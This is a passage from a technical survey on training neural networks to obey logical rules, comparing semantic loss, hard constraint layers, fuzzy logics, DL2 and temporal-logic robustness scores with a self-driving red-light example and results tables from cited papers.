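| Sushi rankings | 1.0 | 15.0 | 18.2 | 20.8 |
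| Warcraft routes | 55.0 | 59.4 | not tested | 78.2 |

All of the layer's outputs were valid, compared with 61% to 75% under semantic loss alone in these runs. The guarantee did not reduce accuracy on these tasks, although on Warcraft the layer got slightly fewer individual map squares right than semantic loss, 96.3% against 97.7%. When the layer misses the correct route, it outputs another complete route, which may share few squares with the correct one, whereas a penalised network can get nearly every square right and still leave a gap in the route.

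The layer needs its circuit for every prediction, which adds computation. Semantic loss needs the circuit only during training, so a designer can then discard it and run the network at its normal speed. In their work on semantic loss, Ahmed and colleagues also describe penalised networks that let users switch rules on and off after training without adding computation to predictions.

### Correcting the scores

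Another kind of layer needs less computation and changes a score only when a rule requires it. In *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021) enforce a rule "if a, then b" by replacing the score for b with the larger of the scores for a and b. If a network outputs 0.9 for "red" and 0.4 for "stay", the rule "if the light is red, stay" raises "stay" to 0.9. At any threshold, an image that counts as "red" then also counts as "stay". Rules can have several conditions, including negative ones. Under "if the light is red and the car is not turning right, stay", scores of 0.9 for "red" and 0.2 for "turning right" raise "stay" to at least min(0.9, 1 − 0.2) = 0.8.

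The layer can only raise scores, so every rule must require something. To express "Do not move on red", the designer has to replace the output "move" with "stay".

Adding such a layer without changing the loss can push the network's scores in the wrong direction. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz give an example whose numbers also fit the car. Suppose the light is not red, but the correct action is to stay, perhaps because of a pedestrian. The network outputs 0.3 for "red" and 0.1 for "stay", and the layer raises "stay" to 0.3. Ordinary cross-entropy on the corrected scores has a slope of −1.9 for the network's "red" score and 0 for its "stay" score. Training would therefore raise "red", because the corrected "stay" score comes from it. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz change the loss so that a condition can raise a conclusion's score only when the condition is labelled true. The slopes become 1.4 and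 −10, so training lowers "red" and raises "stay". They prove that for simple "if a, then b" rules, no score gets a gradient in the wrong direction. The new loss needs a label for the light as well as for the action.

Ahmed and colleagues compared their semantic probabilistic layer with an earlier version of this one on 12 datasets with hierarchies of classes. The probabilistic layer got more outputs completely right on 11 datasets and did about equally well on the other. Both layers obeyed every rule on all 12, but on the eight datasets about gene functions, each got less than 8% of the outputs completely right.

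For rules about numbers, *MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) gives the network one branch for each way of meeting the rule. Suppose a car must pass an obstacle with at least 2 metres to spare on either side, so its sideways position x must satisfy x ≥ 2 or x ≤ −2. From an unrestricted output z, one branch computes g(z) + 2 and the other −g(−z) − 2, where g(z) = log(1 + e^z). Because g is always positive, both branches satisfy the rule for every value of z. For z = 0.5, they give 2.97 and −2.47, and the network learns which branch to use.

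Hoernle and colleagues tested this on photographs from 100 classes sorted into 20 groups, such as trees. The rule required one group to have a high total probability. A fuzzy-logic penalty raised the share of images that met the rule from 83.8% to 85.8%, and MultiplexNet raised it to 100%. MultiplexNet predicted the right group slightly more often than the penalised network (85.4% against 84.3%) but the right class slightly less often (74.4% against 75.3%). On about 15% of the images, it met the rule by giving a high probability to the wrong group. The number of branches can also become very large, and Ahmed and colleagues estimate that their path problems would need trillions.

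In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 rules for 22 videos filmed from a self-driving car. One rule is that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. They trained six networks to label what each road user and traffic light was doing. More than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, and all six networks sometimes labelled a light both red and green.

Fuzzy penalties with weights of 1, 10 and 100 never reduced these violations significantly. Giunchiglia and colleagues then passed each prediction to a solver that makes all the rules hold while minimising the total weight of the labels it flips. This took about a millisecond at most and always worked. Accuracy fell below that of the uncorrected network when all labels had equal weight, but not when more reliable labels had greater weight. For the best network, the accuracy score was 30.78 without rules,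 31.78 with a penalty, 30.78 with correction and 31.81 with both. The two methods complement each other, since nearly all the gain in accuracy came from the penalty and all of the compliance with the rules came from the correction.

### Restricting generation to valid continuations

A system that writes its output piece by piece can rule out invalid pieces as it goes. One of Nandwani's tasks was to mark who did what to whom in a sentence, with tags for the beginning, middle and end of each phrase. Some tags cannot follow others. At each word, the Viterbi algorithm keeps the most probable valid sequence ending in each tag, so it finds the most probable valid sequence for the whole sentence. The table gives the results with 1% of the training data.

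| Method | F1 score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.0 | 14,857 |
| Primal-dual training | 66.2 | 9,406 |
| Ordinary training, restricted output | 67.9 | 5,737 |
| Primal-dual training, restricted output | 68.7 | 5,039 |

Restricting the output improved both accuracy and compliance with the rules more than training on them did. Thousands of violations remained because a second set of rules linked the tags to the sentence's grammar. The grammatical analysis was not available for test sentences, so the output filter could not check or enforce those rules.

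Restricting the output can also be slow. In another of Nandwani and colleagues' tasks, where the rules connected two kinds of tags, it took 3 to 15 times as long as using the network trained on the rules. When they ran the search until every rule held, accuracy fell below that of the unrestricted network.

In a language model, each token depends on all the earlier ones, so an exact search is usually infeasible. Most systems instead block invalid tokens at each step and rescale the probabilities of the rest, which can distort the result. Suppose a model starts a plan with "go" with probability 0.6 and "wait" with probability 0.4. After "go", a tenth of the probability is on valid continuations, and after "wait", all of it is. Step-by-step blocking still starts with "go" 60% of the time, although plans starting with "go" have only 0.06/0.46 ≈ 13% of the total probability of valid plans. Blocking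 can also reach a dead end where no valid token is left, like a world in modal logic with no accessible world.

### Exact rules and misread lights

One argument for penalties is that a hard layer needs rules without exceptions. Hoernle and colleagues mention the rules that dogs have four legs and fish are in water, which many photographs contradict. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only the rules that every label in their videos satisfied, and left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people do not always do so. Most of the remaining rules describe what can happen on a road rather than what should happen.

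The rules must also be consistent. If no output satisfies them all, Z is 0 and the semantic probabilistic layer has to divide by zero, whereas training with a penalty still produces a compromise. A hard layer also can't make an exception that nobody wrote down, such as edging over the line at a red light to let an ambulance through. Hoernle and colleagues acknowledge that an autonomous system may sometimes have to do something undesirable to prevent something worse. Penalties allow such exceptions, but they can also allow crossing the line just to save time, because λ is weighed only against whatever the task loss rewards. Designers can also combine hard and soft rules. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) describes NESTER, which passes a network's outputs to a program that enforces some rules strictly and others softly.

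The guarantee covers only the output symbols. If the car's two scores are swapped, so that the network gives a red light 0.6 for "red" and outputs 0.9 for "move", the semantic probabilistic layer again removes "red, move" and divides by 0.46. The most probable output is now "not red, move", at 0.78. This output satisfies the rule, but the car drives through the red light because the layer resolved the conflict by changing the light's label. If the camera misses the light altogether, the layer has almost nothing to correct. Blocking words has the same limit, since a text can be toxic without containing any word on the list.

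The guarantee extends to the actual situation if the rule refers to a reliable input. In the grid experiment, the network received the list of available edges, so a valid path was one that really existed. If a traffic light correctly transmitted its colour to the car, the red-light rule would have the same guarantee.

For the second example, a layer can enforce the rule "say 'clear' only if the output 'clear' is true". When the parked van blocks the view, the network can still satisfy this rule by setting both outputs to true. A designer could add an output for "the view is open" and forbid the system to say "clear" unless that output is true. But the network would then have to recognise a blocked view, and the layer cannot check whether it has.

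## Whether the loss depends on how the rule is written

Two people who write the same rule in different words should get the same loss. With semantic loss they do, but not always with a fuzzy logic, which computes a rule's truth degree from the degrees of its parts. With 0.9 for "red" and 0.6 for "move", three equivalent wordings of the red-light rule give these values:

| Wording | Minimum and maximum | Product | Łukasiewicz | Probability |
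|---|---|---|---|---|
| red → ¬move | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| ¬red ∨ (red ∧ ¬move) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| the first formula twice, joined by "and" | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.46 |

The minimum-and-maximum column uses max(1 − a, b) for "if a then b".

Under Łukasiewicz, if "red" or "move" rises any further, the degree stays at 0 and the gradient disappears, so training can't repair the violation. Under the product, −log of the degree doubles from 0.78 to 1.55, which has the same effect as doubling the penalty weight λ. A traffic code that forbids moving on red in both its chapter on signals and its chapter on junctions would unintentionally double the penalty for breaking that ban.

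Stating a rule twice leaves its semantic loss unchanged only if the designer joins both statements into one formula. If each statement has its own loss term and training adds the terms, the repetition doubles the rule's semantic loss.

### The laws that fuzzy logics lose

Suppose "move" is true to degree 0.6. Classical logic requires "p and p" to equal p, "p or not p" to be true, and "p and not p" to be false.

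| Formula | Classical requirement | Minimum and maximum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| move ∧ move | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| move ∨ ¬move | 1 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 1 |
| move ∧ ¬move | 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 |

The minimum satisfies only the first law, Łukasiewicz satisfies only the other two, and the product satisfies none of them. Some implications also give a rule and its contrapositive different degrees. With the implication b/a, "if red, do not move" has degree 0.44, while its contrapositive, "if moving, not red", has degree 0.1/0.6 = 0.17.

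The first law, idempotence, is the one that makes repetition harmless, and the minimum is the only t-norm that has it. A t-norm T never falls when an input rises, and T(a, 1) = a. If a ≤ b and T(a, a) = a, then

a = T(a, a) ≤ T(a, b) ≤ T(a, 1) = a,

so T(a, b) is the smaller of the two. A designer who wants a t-norm that ignores repetition therefore has to accept one that passes a gradient to only one part of an "and".

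### A constraint that was always satisfied

Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to compare semantic loss with a fuzzy penalty on handwritten digits. They wrote the rule "each image shows exactly one digit" as two different formulas, using the Łukasiewicz operators. The first formula always had the value 1. The second differed from 1 by less than 0.01, and because they also added noise to the images, they could not get a useful signal from it however they tuned it. They left both formulas out of their results.

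This can happen with the car's three actions, whose outputs are again 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. One way to write "exactly one action" is "at least one action, and no two together". The Łukasiewicz "or" adds degrees up to a limit of 1, so "at least one" has degree 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1. For stopping and slowing down, "no two together" means "not stop or not slow down", which has degree 1 because 0.3 + 0.8 exceeds 1. The conditions for the other two pairs also have degree 1. The whole formula is therefore completely true, as it is for any outputs that sum to 1.

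The other way is to list the cases: "only stop, or only slow down, or only drive on". This wording has degree 0.4 for the same outputs. If the network has made no choice and all three outputs are one third, the constraint is completely violated in this wording (degree 0) but still completely satisfied in the first (degree 1).

The product operators do much better here, giving 0.61 and 0.54 for the two wordings, on either side of the exact probability of 0.58. Ahmed and colleagues also later got a useful training signal from a product-based penalty. The failed baseline is therefore evidence against the Łukasiewicz operators more than against fuzzy losses in general. In addition, the first formula in Xu and colleagues' appendix, as printed, requires exactly two of three outputs to be true. If they ran that version, its failure is irrelevant to "exactly one".

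Semantic loss depends instead on how the designer interprets the outputs. If the three numbers are the probabilities of one three-way choice, "exactly one action" holds with probability 1. The figure of 0.58 comes from treating them as three separate yes-or-no outputs.

### DL2: losses built from comparisons

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, start from comparisons between numbers instead of truth degrees. Their translation is:

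loss(s ≤ t) = max(s − t, 0)
loss(s ≠ t) = a fixed positive number if s = t, otherwise 0
loss(A and B) = loss(A) + loss(B)
loss(A or B) = loss(A) · loss(B)

They prove that the loss is 0 exactly when the constraint holds.

DL2 handles "not" by rewriting the formula. It moves each "not" inward, for example by turning "not (A and B)" into "not A or not B", until each one applies to a single comparison. It then reverses the comparison, so "not (s ≤ t)" becomes "t < s". DL2 has no general rule for calculating the loss for "not A" from the loss for A, because the loss for A can be 0 whether A holds by a small or a large margin, and that margin determines how far "not A" is from being true.

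Stating the red-light rule in DL2 requires thresholds, such as "red is at most 0.5, or move is at most 0.1". The loss is the product of the amounts by which the outputs exceed these thresholds, here 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Joining two copies of the rule with "and" gives 0.40, and joining them with "or" gives 0.04. All three versions reach 0 for the same outputs, so the wording changes the strength of the training signal but not which outputs count as compliant. Units have the same effect. If a car must keep 2 metres from a cyclist and keeps only 1.5, the loss is 0.5 in metres and 50 in centimetres.

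DL2 can also train on inputs outside the training set, which matters for a prohibition that is supposed to hold everywhere. For a rule about every image close to a given one, each training step has two parts:

1. Search the neighbourhood for an image that breaks the rule, by minimising the loss of the rule's negation.
2. Adjust the network's weights to lower the rule's loss on that image.

On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, Fischer and colleagues required the correct class to keep a high probability on all nearby images. Compliance rose from 0% to 99.91%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 92.56% to 92.93%. A stricter rule limited how fast the outputs may change between any two nearby images. Compliance rose from 0% to 98.64%, but accuracy fell from 92.79% to 81.10%. Compliance with a third rule, about images on the line between two others, reached only 53.16%. Training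 included a search for violations, and each pass over the data took about ten times as long as in ordinary training. The search follows gradients and can miss violations, so true compliance may be lower than measured, even for the rule that reached 99.91%.

Rules can replace labels if they determine the answer. Fischer and colleagues trained a network to predict distances in a graph from rules alone, such as "neighbours differ by at most one step". Its mean squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.0895 for a network trained on the correct distances.

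### Margins in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic expresses rules about quantities that change over time, such as "stay behind the stop line for the next six seconds". Its robustness score is a signed margin that measures how safely a rule holds or how badly it is broken. For the stop line, the margin at each moment is the car's distance from the line, which is negative once the car has crossed it. "And" takes the smallest margin and "or" the largest, "always" and "eventually" respectively do the same over time, and "not" reverses the sign. If the car stops half a metre before the line, the score is 0.5, and if it rolls 0.3 metres over, the score is −0.3. Training can penalise negative scores.

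Repeating a rule doesn't change the smallest margin. But using the smallest margin as the score creates what Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call the shadowing problem. Suppose the car is 1 metre over the stop line and 1 metre too close to the kerb. If it corrects only one of these errors, the score stays at −1 and doesn't reflect the improvement.

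### Properties that exclude one another

Varnai and Dimarogonas asked which properties an "and" for such margins can have together. The important ones are:

- **Soundness:** the sign of the score shows whether the rule holds.
- **Idempotence:** repeating a rule changes nothing.
- **Smoothness:** the score and its gradient have no jumps.
- **Shadow-lifting:** when all parts are equal (and not 0), improving any one of them raises the score.
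- **Associativity:** it makes no difference how the designer groups the parts.

They proved that no "and" can be sound, idempotent and smooth. If the first of two margins is 0 and the second is positive, a sound and continuous score must be 0, because it changes sign when the first margin does. This holds for every positive value of the second margin, so at the point where both margins are 0, the score has no slope in the second margin. By the same argument, it has no slope in the first. If both margins rise from 0 to a small ε, a smooth score therefore changes by much less than ε, but idempotence requires it to rise to ε.

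Their second result is that an idempotent "and" with shadow-lifting can't be associative. Compare the margins 1, 1, 1 + ε with 1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε. If "and" is associative, idempotence lets equal margins merge, so both lists reduce to 1, 1 + ε. Raising the second margin therefore leaves the result unchanged, which violates shadow-lifting.

These results apply to functions that compute the value of "and" from the values of its parts. They don't apply to semantic loss, because the probability that two rules both hold depends on more than their separate probabilities. If A holds with probability 0.46, "A and A" also holds with probability 0.46, but two independent rules that each hold with probability 0.46 hold together with probability 0.21.

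Varnai and Dimarogonas built a score that is sound, idempotent, shadow-lifting and smooth except where several parts tie for the smallest margin. It is not associative, and it sometimes falls when a part improves. For example, if one requirement stays broken at −1, then with the setting from their experiments the score is −1 when the second margin is also −1, rises to −0.92 at −0.6, and falls back to −0.97 at 0. Fully repairing the second requirement therefore scores worse than partly repairing it.

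The test ran each configuration 25 times on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two places. Successful runs using the new score found a compliant path 20% to 25% faster than those using the minimum. When the robot's exploration was unguided, however, 84% of runs using the minimum found a feasible solution, compared with 60% of runs using the new score.

### Machine-checked proofs

Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, proposed a common language for these logics so that one written rule could generate the loss for each. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, wrote six of the logics in that language and checked their properties with Coq, a program that verifies proofs step by step, because proofs about them are easy to get slightly wrong by hand. In the table, "sound" means that a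 formula with the value for "true" is true, and likewise for "false". "Temporal" is Varnai and Dimarogonas's new score.

| Logic | Idempotent | Associative | Sound | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | without negation | yes |
| Temporal | yes | no | without negation | yes |

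The sixth logic, named after Ronald Yager, has the same entries as Łukasiewicz. Łukasiewicz is unsound because its "or" adds the degrees of its parts, up to a maximum of 1, so two false statements can combine into a fully true one. For example, a car doing 21 would count as fully compliant with "speed at most 20, or speed plus one at most 20". Both parts are false, but the common language's scale for comparisons gives "21 ≤ 20" degree 0.98 and "22 ≤ 20" degree 0.95, so the "or" returns 1.

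In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) added algebraic laws and rules of formal proof to the comparison. No logic has every property on their list, but they consider the product and DL2 the most promising. They also found errors in earlier proofs. In the common language, the scaling of comparisons to values between 0 and 1 was faulty, and the published proof that the temporal score has shadow-lifting left out cases.

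A logic with good algebraic properties can still produce a bad loss. In the 2026 version of product logic, the negation of p is 1 if p is exactly 0, and 0 otherwise. If "move" has degree 0.6, "do not move" and the red-light rule both have degree 0, and neither has a gradient.

### The logics on the same task

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, trained image classifiers with several of these logics. They used a tenth of Fashion-MNIST and half of CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and made 10% of the labels wrong. A typical rule was "if the network gives 'car' a probability of at least 0.1, it ranks 'truck' at least as high as 'dog'". All the fuzzy versions used the product for "and" and differed only in how they defined implication. The table shows selected results in percent, with the penalty weight λ for each dataset.

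| Loss | Fashion: accuracy | Fashion: rule met | CIFAR: accuracy | CIFAR: rule met | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 77.55 | 84.31 | 79.06 | 48.65 | – |
| DL2 | 77.88 | 89.15 | 78.55 | 52.21 | 0.6; 0.4 |
| max(1 − a, b) | 75.39 | 80.59 | 78.82 | 72.94 | 0.8; 0.6 |
| 1 − a + ab | 76.79 | 92.56 | 79.14 | 80.51 | 0.8; 0.8 |
| Łukasiewicz | 64.64 | 97.28 | 76.06 | 87.75 | 4; 6 |
| b/a | 67.25 | 95.54 | 74.83 | 88.67 | 3; 10 |

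The product implication 1 − a + ab offers the best compromise in this selection. The models in the last two rows meet the rule more often, but their weights are several times as high, so the figures don't separate the effect of the logic from that of the weight. Flinkow and colleagues tried 15 weights for each combination and found that a poorly chosen weight can make a theoretically bad implication perform better than a good one. They also write that every logic improved compliance, but max(1 − a, b) lowered it on Fashion-MNIST.

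One experiment compared versions of "and" on German traffic signs. The rule required the total probability of each group of similar signs, such as speed limits, to be either very high or very low. Compliance rose from 50% to between 74% and 78%. The minimum had the lowest compliance, 74.20%, as its lack of shadow-lifting would suggest, but Łukasiewicz also lacks shadow-lifting and had the highest, 78.43%. Shadow-lifting, the property theorists consider most important for training, therefore made little difference on this task.

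### Why designers accept the dependence

van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, found that the combinations of operators that learned best no longer satisfied the usual logical laws. That counts against choosing a loss by its algebra, at least when accuracy is the aim.

The stronger defence of fuzzy losses is that they need less computation than exact counting. One example rule is "every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest". For ten objects in a picture, this rule involves 100 statements about which object is part of which, and 30 about whether each object is a chair, a cushion or an armrest. A fuzzy loss evaluates 100 copies of the rule. Exact counting has to cover 2¹³⁰ assignments unless the rule has a small circuit, and it can't treat the copies separately because they share statements. In *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning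 Systems*, van Krieken (2024) instead trains a second network to estimate the count.

Designers can also standardise how rules are written, for example by converting every rule to a list of "or" statements joined by "and", then deleting duplicates so that repeating a rule has no effect. They still have to choose the standard form, and for "exactly one action" under Łukasiewicz logic, that choice determines whether an undecided network satisfies the rule to degree 1 or 0.

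## Whether training changes the action or the perception

Training can satisfy "if red, do not move" by making the car stay put, as intended, or by making it stop detecting red. The formula red → ¬move does not distinguish between the two, and neither does any equivalent formula, so the loss function and the current state of the network determine which output changes.

### The pull on each output

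Write r for "red" and m for "move". If the outputs are independent, the car breaks the rule with probability rm, and the semantic loss is

L = −log(1 − rm).

L rises with r at a rate of m/(1 − rm), and r rises with its logit z_r at a rate of r(1 − r). Multiplying these rates, and doing the same for "move", gives

∂L/∂z_r = rm(1 − r)/(1 − rm)

∂L/∂z_m = rm(1 − m)/(1 − rm).

Both slopes are positive. They share the factor rm/(1 − rm), the odds that the car breaks the rule, and differ only in the factors 1 − r and 1 − m, so the output further from 1 has the larger slope.

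| Outputs | Pull on "red" | Pull on "move" |
|---|---|---|
| red 0.9, move 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| red 0.6, move 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

The loss is 0.78 in both rows, but when the network is uncertain about the light and assigns a high probability to moving, training mainly lowers the probability it assigns to the light being there.

Each pull also equals the output minus its probability given that the rule holds. For "red", the outputs in the second row give a conditional probability of 0.06/0.46 = 0.13, so the pull is 0.6 − 0.13 = 0.47. Training thus revises the network's score for the light as if nobody ever broke the rule. That reasoning would be sound if the rule were a law of nature, but drivers can run red lights.

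The imbalance persists as training continues. Dividing one slope by the other shows that the difference between z_r + e^(z_r) and z_m + e^(z_m) stays constant if the steps are small and each logit can change freely. If "red" starts at 0.9 and "move" at 0.6, "move" reaches 0.01 when "red" is still at 0.78. With the starting values swapped, "red" falls to 0.01 while "move" is still at 0.78. The rule then holds with probability 0.99, but the car drives through the red light.

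The ratio of the two pulls is (1 − r) to (1 − m) for every loss that depends only on the product rm, including the simple product penalty. A larger penalty weight strengthens both pulls by the same factor, so it doesn't change this ratio.

### White ravens

van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, studied this problem with the rule "all ravens are black" and a network that reports a white raven. They list four possible responses:

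- Modus ponens: trust "raven" and change the colour to black.
- Modus tollens: trust "not black" and conclude that the bird is not a raven.
- Distrust: change both.
- Exception: accept that this raven is white.

Modus ponens and modus tollens repair the rule equally well, which connects the problem to Carl Hempel's raven paradox. If black ravens are evidence that all ravens are black, and evidence for a statement is also evidence for any equivalent statement, then a green apple is evidence too, because it supports the equivalent statement that all non-black things are non-ravens. A fuzzy loss likewise gives a thousand black ravens and one white raven the same score as a thousand green apples and one white raven. Green lights raise the score of the red-light rule for the same reason.

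van Krieken and colleagues argue that modus tollens is usually the right correction, since most things are neither black nor ravens. That is a good argument when both outputs are perceptions. van Krieken's thesis gives a similar example with a traffic light that a network scores as red and green at once, where the gradient may lower "red". The argument doesn't carry over to "if red, do not move", because "move" is the car's own choice. The car's decision to move is no evidence that the light is green.

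### Where each implication sends its gradient

Fuzzy implications differ in how they divide the gradient between the condition and the conclusion. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the rate at which the rule's truth degree rises as "red" falls, and the second is the rate at which it rises as "move" falls. Both rates are with respect to the outputs, not the logits.

| Implication | Degree of "if a then b" | red 0.9, move 0.6 | red 0.6, move 0.9 | red 0.05, move 0.9 |
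|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | b if b < a, otherwise 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Goguen | b/a if b < a, otherwise 1 | 0.49 and 1.11 | 0.28 and 1.67 | 0 and 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Kleene-Dienes | max(1 − a, b) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ab | 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.90 and 0.05 |
| Sigmoidal, s = 9 | see below | 1.34 and 2.01 | 2.01 and 1.34 | 0.13 and 0.01 |

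The Kleene-Dienes implication belongs to the logic that uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search* (2025) proves that the gradient in this logic follows a single path through the formula and pushes one variable towards the opposite truth value. For the red-light rule, that variable is whichever output is less certain, so if that is "red", only "red" gets a gradient.

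van Krieken and colleagues designed the sigmoidal implication to reduce the gradient on cases that already satisfy the rule. It passes the Reichenbach degree I through an S-shaped curve:

((1 + e^(s/2)) · σ(s(I − ½)) − 1)/(e^(s/2) − 1).

At a green light, this cuts the pull on "red" from 0.90 to 0.13. Because the curve depends only on I, it scales both pulls by the same factor, so it changes how much each image affects training but not which output is pulled harder.

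The Gödel implication never changes "red", which suits a prohibition, but it lowers "move" at full strength even when "red" is probably false. If "red" is 0.1 and "move" is 1, it lowers "move" at a rate of 1, which would teach the car to stop at green lights. The Goguen implication lowers "move" at a rate of 10.

In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, van Krieken and colleagues tested the implications on handwritten digits with 1% of the labels. The rules included "if both images show a zero, they show the same digit" and "if one image shows a zero and the other shows the same digit, the other is a zero". In the table, an update counts as correct if it raises the truth value the model assigns to a conclusion that is in fact true, or lowers the value it assigns to a condition that is false.

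| Implication | Accuracy (%) | Gradient on the conclusion (%) | Correct, conclusion (%) | Correct, condition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 95.2 | – | – | – |
| Gödel | 90.5 | 100 | 5 | – |
| Goguen | 93.6 | 99 | 0 | 87 |
| Łukasiewicz | 96.0 | 50 | 7 | 93 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 95.7 | 8 | 82 | 98 |
| Reichenbach | 96.3 | 9 | 73 | 98 |
| Sigmoidal | 96.3 | 14 | 53 | 96 |

The Gödel and Łukasiewicz implications push the conclusion in the same way, but only Łukasiewicz also pushes the condition. Adding that push raised accuracy from 90.5% to 96.0%, so the backward inference helped. Van Krieken and colleagues calculate that only a value above 99% in the last column is clearly better than guessing, so the high figures there are less impressive than they look.

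The 2020 experiments support the same conclusion. Training only on the rule "if both images show a zero, they show the same digit", and its counterparts for the other digits, gave 95.6% accuracy, against 95.0% without rules. The digits appear only in the condition of these rules, so training could never produce a new positive example of a digit, and 95% of the gradient went to the condition. The sigmoidal implication reached 97.3%, compared with 97.0% for Łukasiewicz and 96.9% for Reichenbach. In the later study, it tied with Reichenbach under the Adam optimiser and did better only under plain gradient descent.

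### Satisfying a rule by denying its condition

In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li and colleagues remove the label from every handwritten 6 and instead train the network with the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule by learning to recognise sixes, or by no longer recognising upside-down sixes as nines. Li and colleagues call the second outcome shortcut satisfaction, meaning that the network satisfies the rule in the same easy way for all inputs.

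Their remedy gives each part of an "or" its own weight. If C₁ is the amount by which "not a 9 upside down" fails and C₂ the amount by which "a 6" fails, the cost of the rule is

min over τ of τC₁ + (1 − τ)C₂, with τ between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts τ along with the network, so the emphasis can gradually shift between the two ways of satisfying the rule. DL2 instead multiplies C₁ and C₂.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) repeated the test with more systems, including DeepStochLog, which combines networks with probabilistic grammars, and the paper's own method, which encodes the rules as a matrix. The table shows overall accuracy and, for images of a 6, how often the network denied the condition and how often it recognised the 6, all in percent.

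| Method | 2024: accuracy | Condition denied | 6 recognised | 2026: accuracy | Condition denied | 6 recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 | – | – | – |
| Semantic loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Logic tensor network | – | – | – | 60.5 | 99.6 | 7.8 |
| Adjustable weights (Li) | 98.8 | 49.7 | 97.7 | 83.5 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
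| DeepStochLog | – | – | – | 97.0 | 35.0 | 97.7 |
| Matrix encoding | – | – | – | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 |

Networks trained with semantic loss or DL2 almost always followed the rule but did not learn to recognise any 6s. In the 2026 test, training with semantic loss or the logic tensor network gave much lower overall accuracy than training without the rule, so recognition of other digits suffered too.

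Li's method failed completely in the 2026 test, although it had reached 97.7% in its own paper. Takemura and Inoue may have trained it too little, as they used only 10,000 examples and five passes. But nothing in the method favours the rule's conclusion. Li and colleagues prove that the weights settle on whichever part of the "or" has the smallest loss. With the thresholds "red is at most 0.5" and "move is at most 0.1", a car with an uncertain 0.6 for "red" and 0.9 for "move" gives losses of 0.1 and 0.8, so the weight would shift to "red".

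The method also did better than the other methods on Li's other tasks. With 2% of the labels, it recognized 65.1% of handwritten formulas correctly, compared with 62.9% for DL2 and 57.4% for training without rules. Its outputs satisfied the grammar rule 82.4% of the time, compared with 57.5% for DL2 and 64.0% without rules.

Takemura and Inoue attribute their success to giving each logical statement its own network output, which they say forces a definite classification. Their results only partly support this. NeurASP, which also has explicit statements of this kind, recognised no sixes. When they hid the 9 instead, the matrix method recognised only 65.6% of nines, while DeepStochLog recognised 96.2%.

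A single compliance figure doesn't show any of this. Sulc and Naddour handle this well when they check learned accessibility relations against axioms such as 4 and 5. They report how many cases test an axiom and how well it holds in those cases, and they leave the score undefined if there are none. They also compare the score with those of 100 random relations of similar shape. A similar report for the car would give the number of lights that were really red and the share of those at which the car stayed put.

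### Images to which the rule does not apply

Semantic loss also pulls "red" down on images of green lights. With "red" at 0.05 and "move" at 0.9, it pulls the logit of "red" down by 0.045, which is correct for that image. But suppose a batch has 97 such images and three of red lights, with outputs of 0.9 for "red" and 0.6 for "move". The pulls then total 4.7 on the logit of "red" and 1.9 on the logit of "move". Since the network uses the same weights for all images, its output for "red" may also fall on the images of red lights.

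*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) calls this tendency implication bias. A loss has it if making a rule's condition less true still improves the rule's score when the condition is already nearly false. The paper demonstrates this with four groups of points, each with its own colour and shape. The network was trained with labels for shapes only, plus one rule, either "if blue, then circle" or "if circle, then blue". It recognised the colours correctly before this training, but afterwards it classified nothing as blue. With one of the rules it also got shapes wrong, despite having labels for them.

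He and colleagues give less weight to examples with a low loss. One version drops every example whose loss is below a threshold, another squares each loss, and a third squares only the losses below the threshold. Squaring multiplies an example's gradient by twice its loss. With their loss function, that factor is 0.91 for the car's violation and 0.07 for the green light.

In their main test, four photographs form an equation such as 5 + 2 = 07, with ten kinds of object standing for the digits. The table shows the percentage of photographs classified correctly.

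| Labels per class | Reichenbach | Semantic loss | Squared losses | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
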